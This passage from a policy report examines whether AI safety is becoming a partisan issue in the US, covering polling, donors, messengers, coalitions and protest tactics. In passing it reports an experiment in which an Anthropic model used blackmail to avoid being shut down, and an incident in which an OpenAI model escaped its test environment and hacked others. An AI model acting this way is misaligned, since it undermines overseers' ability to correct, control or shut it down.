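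Many voters also don't yet see AI as something the parties disagree about. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey comparing Trump with Kamala Harris, 24% of adults thought Harris would have handled AI regulation about the same as Trump did, a higher share than for any other issue. Democrats and Republicans were equally likely to give this answer. These people could still learn something new from a party cue.

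### The reputations of AI companies

The Axios Harris Poll 100 is a yearly survey of how Americans see well-known companies. In 2024, OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. By May 2026 the gap had grown to 12 points, according to Axios, and the party gaps for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok had widened too. Asked about AI itself, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion had improved over the past year.

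Cue-taking is a plausible explanation, because Trump returned to office in between and embraced the industry. The best evidence for it is Anthropic, the exception. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the government use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. If Republicans judge AI companies partly by how Trump treats them, they should be cooler towards Anthropic than towards OpenAI, relative to Democrats. Consistent with this, Anthropic's party gap was only 1 point.

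However, The Washington Times notes that Anthropic was new to the survey in 2026, so its gap may have been just as small before the dispute. People may also have reacted to the dispute itself. A Democrat who dislikes government surveillance could admire Anthropic's refusal without hearing what any politician said about it.

Other companies' partisan gaps probably have little to do with AI. Elon Musk, who owns X, is popular with Republicans but unpopular with Americans overall. OpenAI lost some goodwill by moving away from its nonprofit origins, which may have bothered Democrats more than Republicans.

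Age is unlikely to explain much of an 11-point change in two years. Axios suggests that it plays a part, since young people lean Democratic and fear for entry-level jobs. But the age profile of each party changes slowly, and 42% of Generation Z expected AI to harm the jobs and wages of people like them, compared with 37% of baby boomers.

### Confidence in the government's ability to regulate

Pew Research Center's figures on confidence in government changed even more, mostly among Democrats. Between 2024 and February 2026, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 54% to 74%, while the Republican share fell from 70% to 61%.

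The simplest explanation is that people distrust a government run by the other party. Joe Biden was president during the earlier survey and Donald Trump during the later one. A separate Pew survey from March 2025 supports this. Anderson and Bishop report that 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, but only 36% trusted the United States. Among Republicans, 33% trusted the European Union and 54% trusted the United States. Democrats had evidently not lost faith in regulation in general. Many who doubt that the Trump administration can regulate AI well presumably want it to do more.

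A new president does not change who runs companies, yet the party gap in confidence in companies still moved by 13 points over the same period, compared with 29 points for government. Distrust of the governing party may therefore explain much of the change for government, but it does not fully explain the change for companies.

Voters may now associate AI companies with the Trump administration. In a Morning Consult poll from December 2025, voters said by two to one that the administration was too close to large technology companies, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against those companies' power. Seeing AI executives with Trump could have made Democrats warier of their companies and Republicans warmer towards them. This would be a kind of cue, although it would not convey a position on safety rules.

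### Republican voters since September 2026

When Trump rejected an AI slowdown on 13 September, he gave Republican voters their clearest cue so far. *Trump and AI*, a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15–16 September, suggests that most Republicans had missed it. Of the Republicans polled, 42% thought Trump gave priority to innovation in AI, 28% thought he gave priority to safety and 30% weren't sure.

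Asked what mattered most to them, 73% of Republicans chose safety and 18% chose innovation. Since 42% believed that Trump put innovation first, most of the Republicans who had noticed his preference did not share it. "Safety" is an easy answer to give in a poll, though, and some people who care about safety may have assumed that a president they like does too.

Trump may still have considerable influence on opinion about AI. In the same poll, 77% of Republicans approved of his performance as president but only 40% approved of his handling of AI, while 42% were unsure and 18% disapproved. In Barber and Pope's experiment, people who approved of Trump and people who knew little about politics were among the most likely to follow him. Many Republicans seem similarly open to following him on AI, since they approve of him and haven't decided what they think of his AI policy.

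Republican opinion of AI improved after Trump hosted technology executives at a summit and argued that their companies should regulate themselves. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) reports that 54% of Republicans viewed AI favourably and 39% unfavourably on 1–5 October, compared with 47% and 48% in September. The net score, favourable minus unfavourable, rose by 16 points in about a month.

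Trump probably didn't cause the whole rise. The net score among all Americans also rose, by 10 points, and 59% of Americans had heard little or nothing about the summit and the order he signed there. Even after the rise, the Republican score was slightly lower than in December 2025, so the September score may have been a temporary dip while the warnings from AI executives were in the news.

Trump has little credibility on AI outside his party. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) found that 57% of Americans thought he had handled the issue poorly, up 7 points since March. Republican voters are also hearing other views from within their party. ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026) reported that many of the party's midterm candidates disagreed with him about AI. Some Republicans who oppose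 a slowdown may also find the argument about China convincing regardless of who makes it.

### An experiment that would answer the question

Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether party cues affect support for AI safety. They would give every participant the same description of one concrete proposal about catastrophic risk, and vary only the named supporters and opponents. The proposal could be a law requiring independent tests, before a powerful AI system is released, of whether it could escape human control.

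| What participants learn | What their answers would show |
|---|---|
| Nothing about who supports the proposal | Support without a cue, and which party people assume is behind it |
| Democratic leaders support it | Whether Democrats' support alone puts Republicans off |
| Democratic leaders support it and Trump opposes it | How much further Republican support falls when Trump objects |
| Trump supports it | Whether he can win over Republicans, and whether he loses Democrats |
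| Leaders of both parties support it | Whether agreement raises support among everyone |
| A protest movement supports it | Whether a movement puts Republicans off before politicians take sides |

Researchers need to test the effects of Democratic support and Republican opposition separately, because the two usually occur together in real disputes. Ma and Miles (2025) randomly varied both parties' positions on a hypothetical trade agreement and found that people supported it less if their own party opposed it or the other party supported it. Nobody knows whether both effects would appear for AI.

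The experiment could use real quotations from Trump. In September he accepted the idea of guardrails for AI but also wrote that the only one it needed was a "strong and smart" president, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence*. Barber and Pope used his conflicting statements on other issues in the same way.

The main outcome should be support for the proposal on a seven-point scale. Participants should also say whether they would still support it if it slowed American companies down, and how much it would affect their vote. It would also be useful to measure action, for example by letting participants send a message to their member of Congress from within the survey. The researchers could then link each message to the version the sender had read, which Battiston and colleagues could not do with signatures.

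The sample would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need roughly this many people in each:

15.7 ÷ (effect in standard deviations)²

A trial needs about 215 people per group to detect an effect as large as the one Tappin and Hewitt found at first (0.27), and about 930 per group to detect what remained after three days (0.13). Six groups of 930 would require 5,580 Republicans, or about 8,000 recruits if 30% dropped out before the follow-up. Recruiting as many Democrats would bring the sample to about 16,000, only a little larger than Battiston's or Skytte's. Wang's trial, with at most 267 people per group, could detect only effects of about 0.24 or more.

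The researchers should ask for participants' views again after three days and after a month, and question some of them only at the follow-up, as Tappin and Hewitt did. Detecting an effect that had shrunk to 0.1 after a month would take about 1,570 people per group. They should also repeat the experiment about once a year, since a single experiment could mislead if most people already knew where the parties stood.

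If Republican support fell only when Trump objected, advocates would have reason to worry less about having Democratic allies and more about keeping Trump from objecting. If it fell as soon as Democrats endorsed the proposal, even a neutral movement could lose Republicans once Democrats took up its cause. A fall in Republican support in the protest group would be the worst result for people who want a mass movement, because it would mean the movement itself could put Republicans off.

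## Donors and messengers as partisan signals

Few voters or officials can judge for themselves whether an AI system might escape human control. Many instead judge the person making the claim, and it is often easy to find out who pays that person. Donors can therefore make AI safety look partisan before any party leader takes a position on it.

Opponents look up a donor's other giving, publicise whatever their own side will dislike, and describe everyone the donor has funded the same way. A research group that has never endorsed a candidate can then come to be seen as left-wing because its main funder gives to Democrats. The claim that someone paid for an argument can also weaken it with supporters of both parties, since people in Robison's experiments followed their own party less after learning that lobbyists and donors had influenced its position.

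Most voters have probably never heard of the donors. The names matter first to officials, journalists and activists, who then describe the donors with labels that other people recognise, such as "woke" or "globalist".

### Who pays for AI safety advocacy

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025, has funded AI safety for about a decade, mostly with money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It openly aims to affect policy, and its *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* defines the field it supports as including "policies, laws, processes, politics, and institutions". Much of the money goes to research. For example, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes a $36 million grant to the nonprofit Redwood Research. Although the research isn't tied to a party, Moskovitz is publicly associated with the Democrats,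 having pledged $20 million in 2016 to help Hillary Clinton and other Democrats win.

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was convicted of fraud by a jury in 2023, is no longer a donor, but opponents still bring him up. He funded AI safety work, and FTX invested about $500 million in Anthropic. He also gave about $40 million in the 2022 elections, and most of the gifts he disclosed went to Democrats. After FTX collapsed, he told an interviewer that he had secretly given Republicans about as much. If that is true, his reputation as a Democratic donor came from the half of his giving that was disclosed.

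Anthropic is now a large political donor itself. It gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, and announced another $20 million in July (Anthropic, 2026). Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, founded Public First Action, and its network has a super PAC for each party. Anthropic states that neither donation can be used to influence an election. But Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) described the first as money to back candidates, so the restriction did little to separate the company from the group's election work.

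Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC, which can spend it on elections. The gift appears in federal filings described in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). The nonprofit Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, before Anthropic's second donation, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). At least three-quarters of that came from sources other than Anthropic, and nonprofits of this kind don't have to name their donors.

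Some newer groups are more clearly Democratic. Guardrails Alliance launched in June 2026 with about $5 million from technology workers, unions and parents. Constantin (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance*, identifies the group's leaders, Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, as Democratic operatives. Thomas has said that Republican leaders are on the wrong side of public opinion about AI and that Democrats should step in "boldly". The group also opposes some Democrats, and a few of their colleagues complain that this could help elect Republicans who are less willing to regulate AI.

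Individual donors don't all favour one party. For *AI safety money floods into political races*, Curi (2026) interviewed Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and has given to both Democrats and Republicans. Eliosoff said he started giving because he feared that industry money would frighten candidates into silence, as he thought cryptocurrency money had in 2024.

### Who pays on the other side

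The largest industry network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 and opposes most state regulation of AI. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) lists its main donors from federal filings. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million together. The network argues that passing a federal AI law will take a broad coalition, and it has one committee for Democrats and another for Republicans. By October it had supported more than 15 Democrats and more than 25 Republicans.

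Its donors' other gifts are less balanced. Brockman also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Donald Trump. Raw Story's *'Blockbuster story' links $50 million pro-Trump contributions to death of major safeguard* (2026) summarises an investigation by The Lever that connects technology leaders' donations to pro-Trump causes with the administration's decision to drop a safeguard. The order of events cannot show that the money caused the decision, and Trump had other reasons to favour the industry, including the rivalry with China.

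| Funder or group | Main sources of money | Party signal |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | Research grants have no party label, but Moskovitz is a Democratic donor |
| Public First network | Anthropic, some of its staff and undisclosed donors | Leaders and committees from both parties, but Trump's allies treat Anthropic as an opponent |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI-industry employees, teachers' unions and parents | Democratic operatives run it |
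| Tomorrow Together | Democratic donors | One of its leaders worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign |
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans | Committees for both parties, but some of its main donors have also backed Trump |

Some critics of money in politics see AI donors, including safety-minded companies, as one industry buying influence rather than two opposing camps. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) includes Anthropic in its total of more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies and their leaders ahead of the midterms. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) also treats both networks as part of an industry lobby, though it notes that Public First supports tighter rules.

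### How opponents have used these connections

In late 2024, before anyone had built a sizeable AI safety movement, Ted Cruz tried to discredit an AI safety group through its foreign ties. He asked the Justice Department to investigate whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute that had advised US officials, should have registered as a foreign agent. In the letter, reproduced in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), he wrote that the institute "seemingly focuses on left-wing social policy", citing as evidence that it listed unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI. The institute had been working as insiders usually do, by lobbying officials and co-hosting an invitation-only conference.

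On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture occurs when a business gets the government to write or enforce rules in its favour. Sacks was replying to a post by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

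The accusation was about self-interest rather than left-wing politics, but the dispute soon became more partisan. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei stressed his common ground with Vice President JD Vance. But Nolan (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman also defended the company. Hoffman is one of the Democrats' best-known donors, so his support could have strengthened the impression of partisanship that Anthropic was trying to dispel.

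The attacks became more openly cultural in September 2026, after Amodei called for a slowdown. Their main target was effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good and has supplied much of AI safety's money and staff. A Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Sacks called the organisations linked to the movement a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). The movement is easy to portray as partisan because 70% of its members leaned left in a 2024 survey (cited in Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*).

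A memo by an outside political adviser to Trump then circulated in the White House. The adviser wrote that effective altruists put "shrimp over families" and linked them to abortion and veganism. The memo presented Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, as builders of the movement, and also mentioned Bankman-Fried. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained the memo and report in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that both Amodeis reject the effective altruist label. The memo did not tie its most inflammatory examples directly to Amodei, but a reader who already distrusts him could easily make the connection.

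The conservative writer David Strom made a similar link for the public in *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI* (2026), which used FTX's old investment in Anthropic to tie the company to a convicted fraudster. The investment was real, but it has no bearing on whether Anthropic's warnings are correct.

The left attacks effective altruism too. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) portrays it as a justification for the wealth of Silicon Valley's elite. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that the movement's beliefs were "crazy". These attacks could reduce support for AI safety among Democrats as well, which would be a different problem from a partisan split.

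In the study of September's online campaign mentioned earlier, Johnston sorted more than 10,000 posts into nine lines of attack. All nine became much more common after 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee, resigned with a widely read warning about AI. The accounts that spread them included those of the White House, Leading the Future, and Andreessen and Horowitz's firm. Johnston found the posts by searching for these arguments, so the study cannot show what share of all criticism came from the industry. Some of the busiest critics had no known ties to the industry. People with the same interests may also repeat the same argument without coordinating.

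Republicans in Congress have also questioned the funding of protests against data centers. Representatives Jason Smith and John Moolenaar alleged that China was using tax-exempt groups to oppose the centers, according to *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race* (Nomani and Mizell, 2026). Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate groups supported by the activist Jodie Evans and her husband, Neville Roy Singham, Fox News reported. In a separate letter, six House Republicans complained of "obscure funding streams" in debates about AI (Office of Rep. Lance Gooden, *Gooden Calls for DOJ Probe into Foreign Influence of U.S. AI Policy*). None of this shows that China pays for AI safety work, but if safety advocates join the protests, their opponents could make the same accusation against them.

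### Whether funding makes real support look fake

Leicht wrote that officials were already watching where AI safety groups got their money in 2025, and that senior members of the administration readily dismissed advice they could trace to the main funders. He feared they would dismiss public opinion in the same way once those funders paid for a movement. A politician who hears from 5,000 worried people cares less about their 5,000 votes than about the much larger number of voters who may feel the same. If paid organisers recruited the 5,000, they are weaker evidence of that wider concern, and opponents can dismiss unpaid supporters too.

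Organised calls are weaker evidence of voters' anger than spontaneous ones. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 20% chance that voters are angry about a bill, and then receives 5,000 calls. If nobody organised the callers, that many calls might be 12 times as likely when voters are angry as when they are not, so the senator's estimate should rise to 75%. But a well-funded group could have produced thousands of calls even if voters were not angry. If the calls are only twice as likely when voters are angry, the estimate should rise to just 33%.

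The example also shows a limit of Leicht's argument. Besides calls and protests, senators have evidence of what voters want in independent polls by Pew and the Associated Press, and AI safety donors cannot manufacture those results. A senator who has seen the polls has less reason to conclude that concern about AI is fake. Organised calls could still be useful, because they show that someone is ready to reward or punish the senator over an issue on which voters already agree.

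Accusations of astroturfing do not always work. In 2009 Nancy Pelosi, then the Democratic Speaker of the House, called the Tea Party protests "astroturf". Wealthy conservatives did fund some of the groups involved, yet the movement helped Republicans win the House in 2010. But the Tea Party mainly needed to influence Republicans, who had little reason to believe Pelosi. AI safety advocates, by contrast, need votes from both parties, including the one whose leaders are questioning their funding.

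Leicht recommends narrow organisations that speak for a particular group, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against sexual images of children. Members with an obvious stake in an issue are harder to dismiss as paid activists. Small donations from many members would also help, because no single donor's politics would define the group. A mass base could therefore make AI safety less dependent on the donors who expose it to attack, although someone would probably have to pay to build that base first.

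Garrison Lovely, writing as garrison, is less worried about funders who also give to the other party. He argues that groups rarely refuse money for that reason, since corporations fund both parties all the time. He says famous partisans, such as George Soros on the left or Charles Koch on the right, might be exceptions. On his view, a funder can support progressive and conservative groups at once, and he favours funding right-wing groups that work on AI risk.

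He is probably right about refusals, but Leicht's concern is that a conservative group may accept a Democratic donor's money and then lose Republican officials' trust. Election spending provides even less evidence on this point, because a super PAC does not need a candidate's permission to buy advertisements. A Republican who benefits from Public First's spending has not necessarily agreed to it.

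Lovely's exception may also come to cover more donors, because opponents can make a donor famous by attacking them for long enough, as conservatives did with Soros. Few voters would recognise Moskovitz as a Democratic donor, but Trump's allies targeted Amodei partly because they thought his politics made him an easy target. If they make him a symbol of the left, conservative groups will find it harder to accept Anthropic's money.

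### Experiments on who delivers the message

Much of the research on messengers concerns climate change. In *Correcting misinformation about climate change*, Benegal and Scruggs (2018) tested corrections of false claims about the science, attributing them to Republicans, Democrats or scientists. The corrections attributed to Republicans were the most effective at getting people to accept the scientific consensus, probably because Republicans were speaking against their party's usual interest. Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland's experiment with Republican and military messengers points to a similar conclusion.

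A field experiment suggests that such messengers can also work outside a survey. Goldberg, Gustafson and colleagues (2021), in *Shifting Republican views on climate change through targeted advertising*, showed online videos for a month in two competitive congressional districts. The speakers included a retired Air Force general and a former Republican congressman. A survey of 1,600 people found that the campaign raised Republicans' understanding of the existence, causes and harms of climate change by several percentage points. The whole campaign was designed to appeal to Republicans, so the gain may not be due to the speakers alone.

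Research on COVID-19 vaccines separates the effects of the two parties more clearly. In *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans*, Pink, Chu, Druckman and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment with 1,480 Republicans. Some saw prominent Republicans endorse the vaccine, including Trump on video, some saw Democrats endorse it, including Joe Biden, and a comparison group saw no endorsement. Among unvaccinated participants, intentions to get vaccinated were 5.7% higher after the Republican endorsement than in the comparison group, and 7.0% higher than after the Democratic endorsement. Republicans who saw the Democratic endorsement also said they were less likely to encourage others to get vaccinated.

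Larsen and colleagues (2023) measured vaccinations in *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*, because intentions may not lead to action. They spent about $100,000 on YouTube advertisements in which Trump recommended the vaccine, and showed them in randomly chosen counties. These counties recorded an estimated 103 more vaccinations each on average, or about 104,000 in total. The estimate was imprecise and missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it suggests that a trusted messenger can reach a large audience cheaply.

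These results probably transfer to AI only in part. Republican voters knew that many of their leaders doubted climate science, so a Republican who accepted it was surprising and therefore more credible. AI has no settled party line, and many Republicans are unsure even where Trump stands. A Republican who supports testing AI systems will therefore seem less surprising, but should also find it easier to speak up. Agreeing that a danger exists is also easier than accepting a rule that may slow American companies down. And in these experiments, no other Republican leader told participants that the messenger was wrong.

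Warnings are more believable when they go against the speaker's own interest, which also helps explain the attacks on Anthropic. An executive who asks the government to slow his own industry appears to have something to lose. Sacks's charge of regulatory capture undermines that credibility by attributing a hidden motive to Amodei. The same charge is harder to make against someone who has just given up a job. Johnston cites Blue Rose Research polling that suggests AI's salience rose more in a week after Coxon's resignation than in the previous year, although other warnings were in the news at the same time.

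### Paid influencers

AI safety groups have started paying online creators to reach people who don't read policy papers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that ControlAI, a British nonprofit, had received only about 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration got 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored of SciShow, a popular science series, got 1.8 million. The article also reports that the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, has funded 30 media projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month.

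The eight-week Frame Fellowship supports experienced creators and requires 60% of their output during the program to be about AI's effects on society. They can cover jobs, for example, instead of human extinction. One group of about a dozen people included former climate activists and a creator who had previously made videos about books. One participant, Janet Oganah, said her audience, which is mostly female and includes many viewers from the African diaspora, might not otherwise hear about the subject.

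View counts measure how often people start a video, not whether it changes their minds. Exaggeration can also raise them. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an experiment in which an Anthropic model used blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did badly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper. It then got 10 million views. Viewers drawn in by such a title may trust the next warning less.

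Paying creators is not astroturfing if they disclose who paid and remain free to disagree. Hank Green, whose series ControlAI sponsored, said he leaned towards thinking it silly to expect AI to kill everyone. Even so, the programmes let opponents truthfully say that wealthy nonprofits pay people to spread fear of AI. A fellowship is harder to disclose than a sponsored video because it may influence posts that nobody paid for individually. Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit focused on AI and civil rights, told the Inquirer that money on both sides had polarized the field, with policymakers treating AI safety as something to either embrace or resist.

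### Conservative, populist and religious messengers

Some prominent conservatives already support limits on AI. The former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck endorsed the same declaration of AI policy priorities as Senator Bernie Sanders and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. Labour unions and a conservative think tank also signed it. The priorities included keeping humans in charge and holding companies accountable, which people can support without believing that AI might destroy humanity.

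Religious leaders can reach conservatives without speaking for either party. In May 2025 the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote to Trump urging him to develop AI responsibly, and warned about smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control. The same month, Pope Leo XIV said he had chosen his name partly because of the challenges AI poses to human dignity and work. Both appeals rest on beliefs about what makes people valuable, so it is hard to portray the three men as agents of an AI company. Nobody seems to have tested experimentally how much such messengers change Republicans' views on AI safety.

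Funding a conservative messenger can reduce the independence that makes the messenger useful. In February 2026 Public First Action was backing Marsha Blackburn, the Republican senator who had opposed the moratorium on state AI laws and was running for governor of Tennessee. The Senate had voted on the moratorium seven months before Anthropic announced its first donation to the group, so nobody can plausibly claim the money bought her position. A Republican who takes up AI safety after receiving similar support will not have that defence.

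## How a broad coalition can attach other causes to AI safety

Few people will march over the risk of losing control of AI, so a mass movement for AI safety would need allies with other concerns, such as jobs, data centers, children's safety or corporate power. These allies would bring their own demands, some of which already divide Republicans and Democrats.

### Why the movement needs allies

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Participants repeatedly saw sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk, which includes human extinction, did worst. The method only ranks messages against each other, so it cannot show how many people any of them would persuade to protest.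 In focus groups, people cared about jobs but rarely saw losing one as a reason for political action.

In March 2026, Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial that measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about different harms. On the trial's index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58 and human extinction 14, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on an effective altruism forum. The post also compares two campaigns. PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, while a petition against a data center in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. Signing a petition takes much less effort than marching, but the difference is still large.

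Extinction may not remain such a weak message. The research firm Engagious ran focus groups with conservatives and liberals in July and August 2026 (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). At first it used warnings from AI executives, which failed to persuade conservatives that catastrophe was plausible. When it instead described a real incident, in which an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked others, both sides took the danger much more seriously. Most participants had not heard of the incident. Focus groups are too small to measure public opinion.

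### How bundling changes who can join

Bundling means joining one demand to others, so that supporting it seems to mean supporting them all. Suppose, for illustration, that 75% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans support an AI rule. The movement behind the rule also makes a second demand, which 80% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans support. If views on the two are independent, so that knowing someone's view on one is no help in guessing the other, the share who support both is:

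share who support the rule × share who support the second demand

This gives 60% of Democrats (0.75 × 0.80) and 15% of Republicans (0.60 × 0.25).

| What people support (illustrative) | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI rule | 75% | 60% | 15 points |
| The second demand | 80% | 25% | 55 points |
| Both | 60% | 15% | 45 points |
| At least one | 95% | 70% | 25 points |

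The gap grows from 15 points to 45 even though nobody has changed their mind about AI. Real views are rarely independent, but the gap is at least 30 points however they are correlated. At most 25% of Republicans can support both demands, and at least 55% of Democrats must, because the 75% and the 80% have to overlap by at least that much.

The last row of the table shows the advantage of a coalition. If people can join because they care about either demand, and ignore the other, the movement could recruit from 70% of Republicans instead of 60%. Requiring members to accept both demands can narrow its appeal.

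The fight over federal preemption of state AI laws shows how a loose alliance can work, because the opponents needed to agree only on defeating one measure. Gage's list of opponents includes the Democrat Elizabeth Warren, Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon, and the Republicans Josh Hawley, Marjorie Taylor Greene and Rand Paul. PauseAI US similarly welcomes people with any worry about AI if they accept its proposed solutions, according to Transformer. Participants in the Engagious groups supported the six proposed policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe, which suggests that people can support the same rule for different reasons.

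### Why other aims might take over

An alliance is harder to keep loose once it becomes a permanent movement. Leicht argues that a movement holds together when its members commit to specific demands and judge their success by them, and that this is a poor fit for AI safety because the useful demands keep changing. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, would now have an unworkable demand. Experts can revise a proposal quickly, but activists may see a changed demand as a betrayal. Transparency rules and whistleblower protections are easier to agree on, but he thinks they are too modest to rally a crowd.

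Successes are also hard to see, because nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Road safety campaigners, by contrast, can count deaths, and can move from seatbelts to speed limits without forgetting their aim. Some apparent wins for AI safety may even be setbacks, for example if a company stops releasing its most advanced models but keeps using them internally.

Leicht therefore expects supporters to drift towards broader populist aims. Politicians could then satisfy the movement with a law that regulates AI but does little about its most severe risks.

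Leicht cites Brexit as an example of a movement that succeeded with one fixed demand and could not transfer its support to another. But Nigel Farage, who had led the anti-EU party UKIP, later rebuilt much of that support in Reform UK, with immigration as its main issue. Movements can evidently change their demands, but this offers little reassurance about AI safety, because Farage turned to an issue many voters already cared about, which is the kind of drift Leicht fears.

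A movement could instead make a durable general demand, such as that companies prove they can control a system before building it, and leave the details to experts. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* proposes a similar division of labour. This approach would work only if supporters could recognise and reject a weak bill. Climate groups have the advantage of a shared, measurable goal, limiting warming. Transformer found little cohesion among Hollywood writers striking over AI, residents protesting against data centres and researchers worried about superintelligence.

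### Who gets the blame for extreme activists

On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had posted 34 messages in PauseAI's online chat group, according to Transformer. PauseAI condemned the attack. Leicht had predicted that opponents would use a movement's excesses against expert groups. Most people know little about AI safety, so a widely reported protest could shape their view of everyone in the field. Shared funders would make it easier to allege a connection between the movement and expert groups.

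Evidence is mixed on how the most extreme part of a movement, called its radical flank, affects the movement's moderates. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about the climate. Participants read about an activist group with either peaceful or extreme tactics, then about a moderate group that was the same in every version. In the climate experiment, average support for the moderates was 73 out of 100 when the first group had damaged property and thrown stones at cars, and 69 when it had been peaceful. Extreme tactics reduced support for the group that used them. The benefit to moderates did not differ by party, and extreme demands without extreme tactics did not increase support for them.

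A larger experiment with 8,001 people in France contradicts this. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports that blocking transport or damaging infrastructure reduced support for the activists and for climate policies, and made people less willing to join the movement. More extreme protests reduced support more, and moderates in the movement did not benefit.

Evidence from real protests is somewhat more favourable. Social Change Lab surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil's campaign on the M25 motorway. In *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups*, it reports that greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with greater support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group. Support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.4% to 53.7%, according to *CEF Literature Review April 2026*, published by Climate Emergency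 Fund, which funds climate protest. But the whole country could see the campaign, so there was no unexposed group for comparison. A 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen, summarised in Climate Matters' *How (radical) protest affects publics*, found that radical protest can help or harm moderate groups and concluded that violence makes harm more likely.

AI safety groups should not count on extremists making them look reasonable. In the American experiments, nobody told participants that the moderates and the extremists were connected, and Simpson and colleagues warn that opponents could reverse the benefit by persuading the public that the two are linked. The AI industry already tries to link moderates with a less popular group. Josh Vlasto, a spokesman for its political committees, portrayed Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind a state AI safety law, as a tool of effective altruism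 (Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*).

Expert groups can try to keep their distance from organised protest. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, hired John Sherman as its public engagement director and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he spoke of burning down AI labs. He later said he regretted the language. But staying away from organised protest would not prevent violence by individuals, and Transformer argues that peaceful organising gives angry people something better to do.

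### Keeping unrelated politics out

The 2026 essay *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* imagines an astronomer who warns of an asteroid and also posts constantly about zoning reform. People would reasonably wonder how worried she was about the asteroid. The essay separates "load-bearing" politics, such as treaties and licences for AI companies, from "hobby politics", such as opinions on immigration or the Middle East. It proposes three rules:

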